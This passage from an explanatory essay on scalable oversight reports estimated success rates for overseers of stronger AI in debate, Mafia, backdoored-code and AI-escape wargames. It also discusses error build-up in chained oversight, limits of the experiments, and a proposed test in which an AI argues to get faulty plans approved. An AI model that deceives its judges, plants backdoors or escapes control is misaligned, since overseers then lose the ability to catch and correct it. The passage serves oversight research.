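With equal ratings the chance is one half, and an overseer 400 points behind wins 1 time in 11. Engels and colleagues measured how ratings in each game rose with a model's general ability, for which they used another Elo score based on people's preferences between chatbots. From the fitted lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points ahead in general ability:

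| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two AIs argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

At this gap, listening to the debate is estimated to give the judge almost no benefit. Debate has by far the highest estimate of the four games, but a judge who tossed a coin would also be right half the time. In the other three games, an overseer who acted at random would almost never win. All four estimates fall further as the gap grows.

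The estimates are already based on the best use of intermediate steps. A trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which would oversee a stronger one still, and so on. Each shorter step is more likely to succeed, but all of them have to succeed. If each of four steps works 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain works about 66 per cent of the time.

The games also differed in which side gained more from extra ability. In debates, better models made better judges, but better debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, attackers improved faster than overseers, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, rather than because their backdoors were harder to notice. An organisation that can choose how to oversee an AI should prefer procedures in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the system.

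These figures are extrapolations from models that are now old. The researchers told the models to behave badly in simplified games, and a system that learned to deceive during training might behave differently. The direction of the result is more believable than the exact percentages.

### From school mathematics to superhuman actions

The systems in these experiments were better than their judges, but people could still check their answers. Anyone can find the mistake in the paint problem in a few minutes, or look up the answer to a question about supersonic aircraft in a library. The researchers made judging difficult by limiting time, choosing obscure subjects or using a small AI as the judge. A team of experts might be unable to judge a superhuman system's plan even with a year to study it.

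Judges' failures in easy conditions still suggest how they would do in harder ones. If a critic can win almost every debate about mathematics by writing at length, there is little reason to expect judges to resist long arguments when nobody can look up the answer. It is harder to generalise from judges' successes. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive or flattering arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones when a question has no objective answer. They add that their judge and solver were closely related models, whereas a person overseeing a superhuman AI may fail in quite different ways.

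Their comparison is more realistic if each generation of AI helps to judge the next, which they think may happen. People would then have to trust every one of these judges, and the estimates by Engels and colleagues suggest that errors could build up from one judge to the next.

Judging an action also differs from judging an answer. In the mathematics experiments, the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right. An overseer of a power grid also has to ask what else a plan will do, whether its benefits justify its risks, and what happens if a forecast is wrong. A plan can achieve its stated aim and still be one she should reject, and experiments on school mathematics don't measure whether she would recognise such a plan.

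A closer test would be a harder version of the harmful-variant test. Experienced operators would judge realistic plans, some with planted faults, with explanations written by an AI trained to get every plan approved. The researchers would report the share of faulty plans that the operators accepted. The operators would have to reject about 300 faulty plans in a row to give 95 per cent confidence that their true acceptance rate was below 1 per cent, and even then only for faults of the planted kinds.
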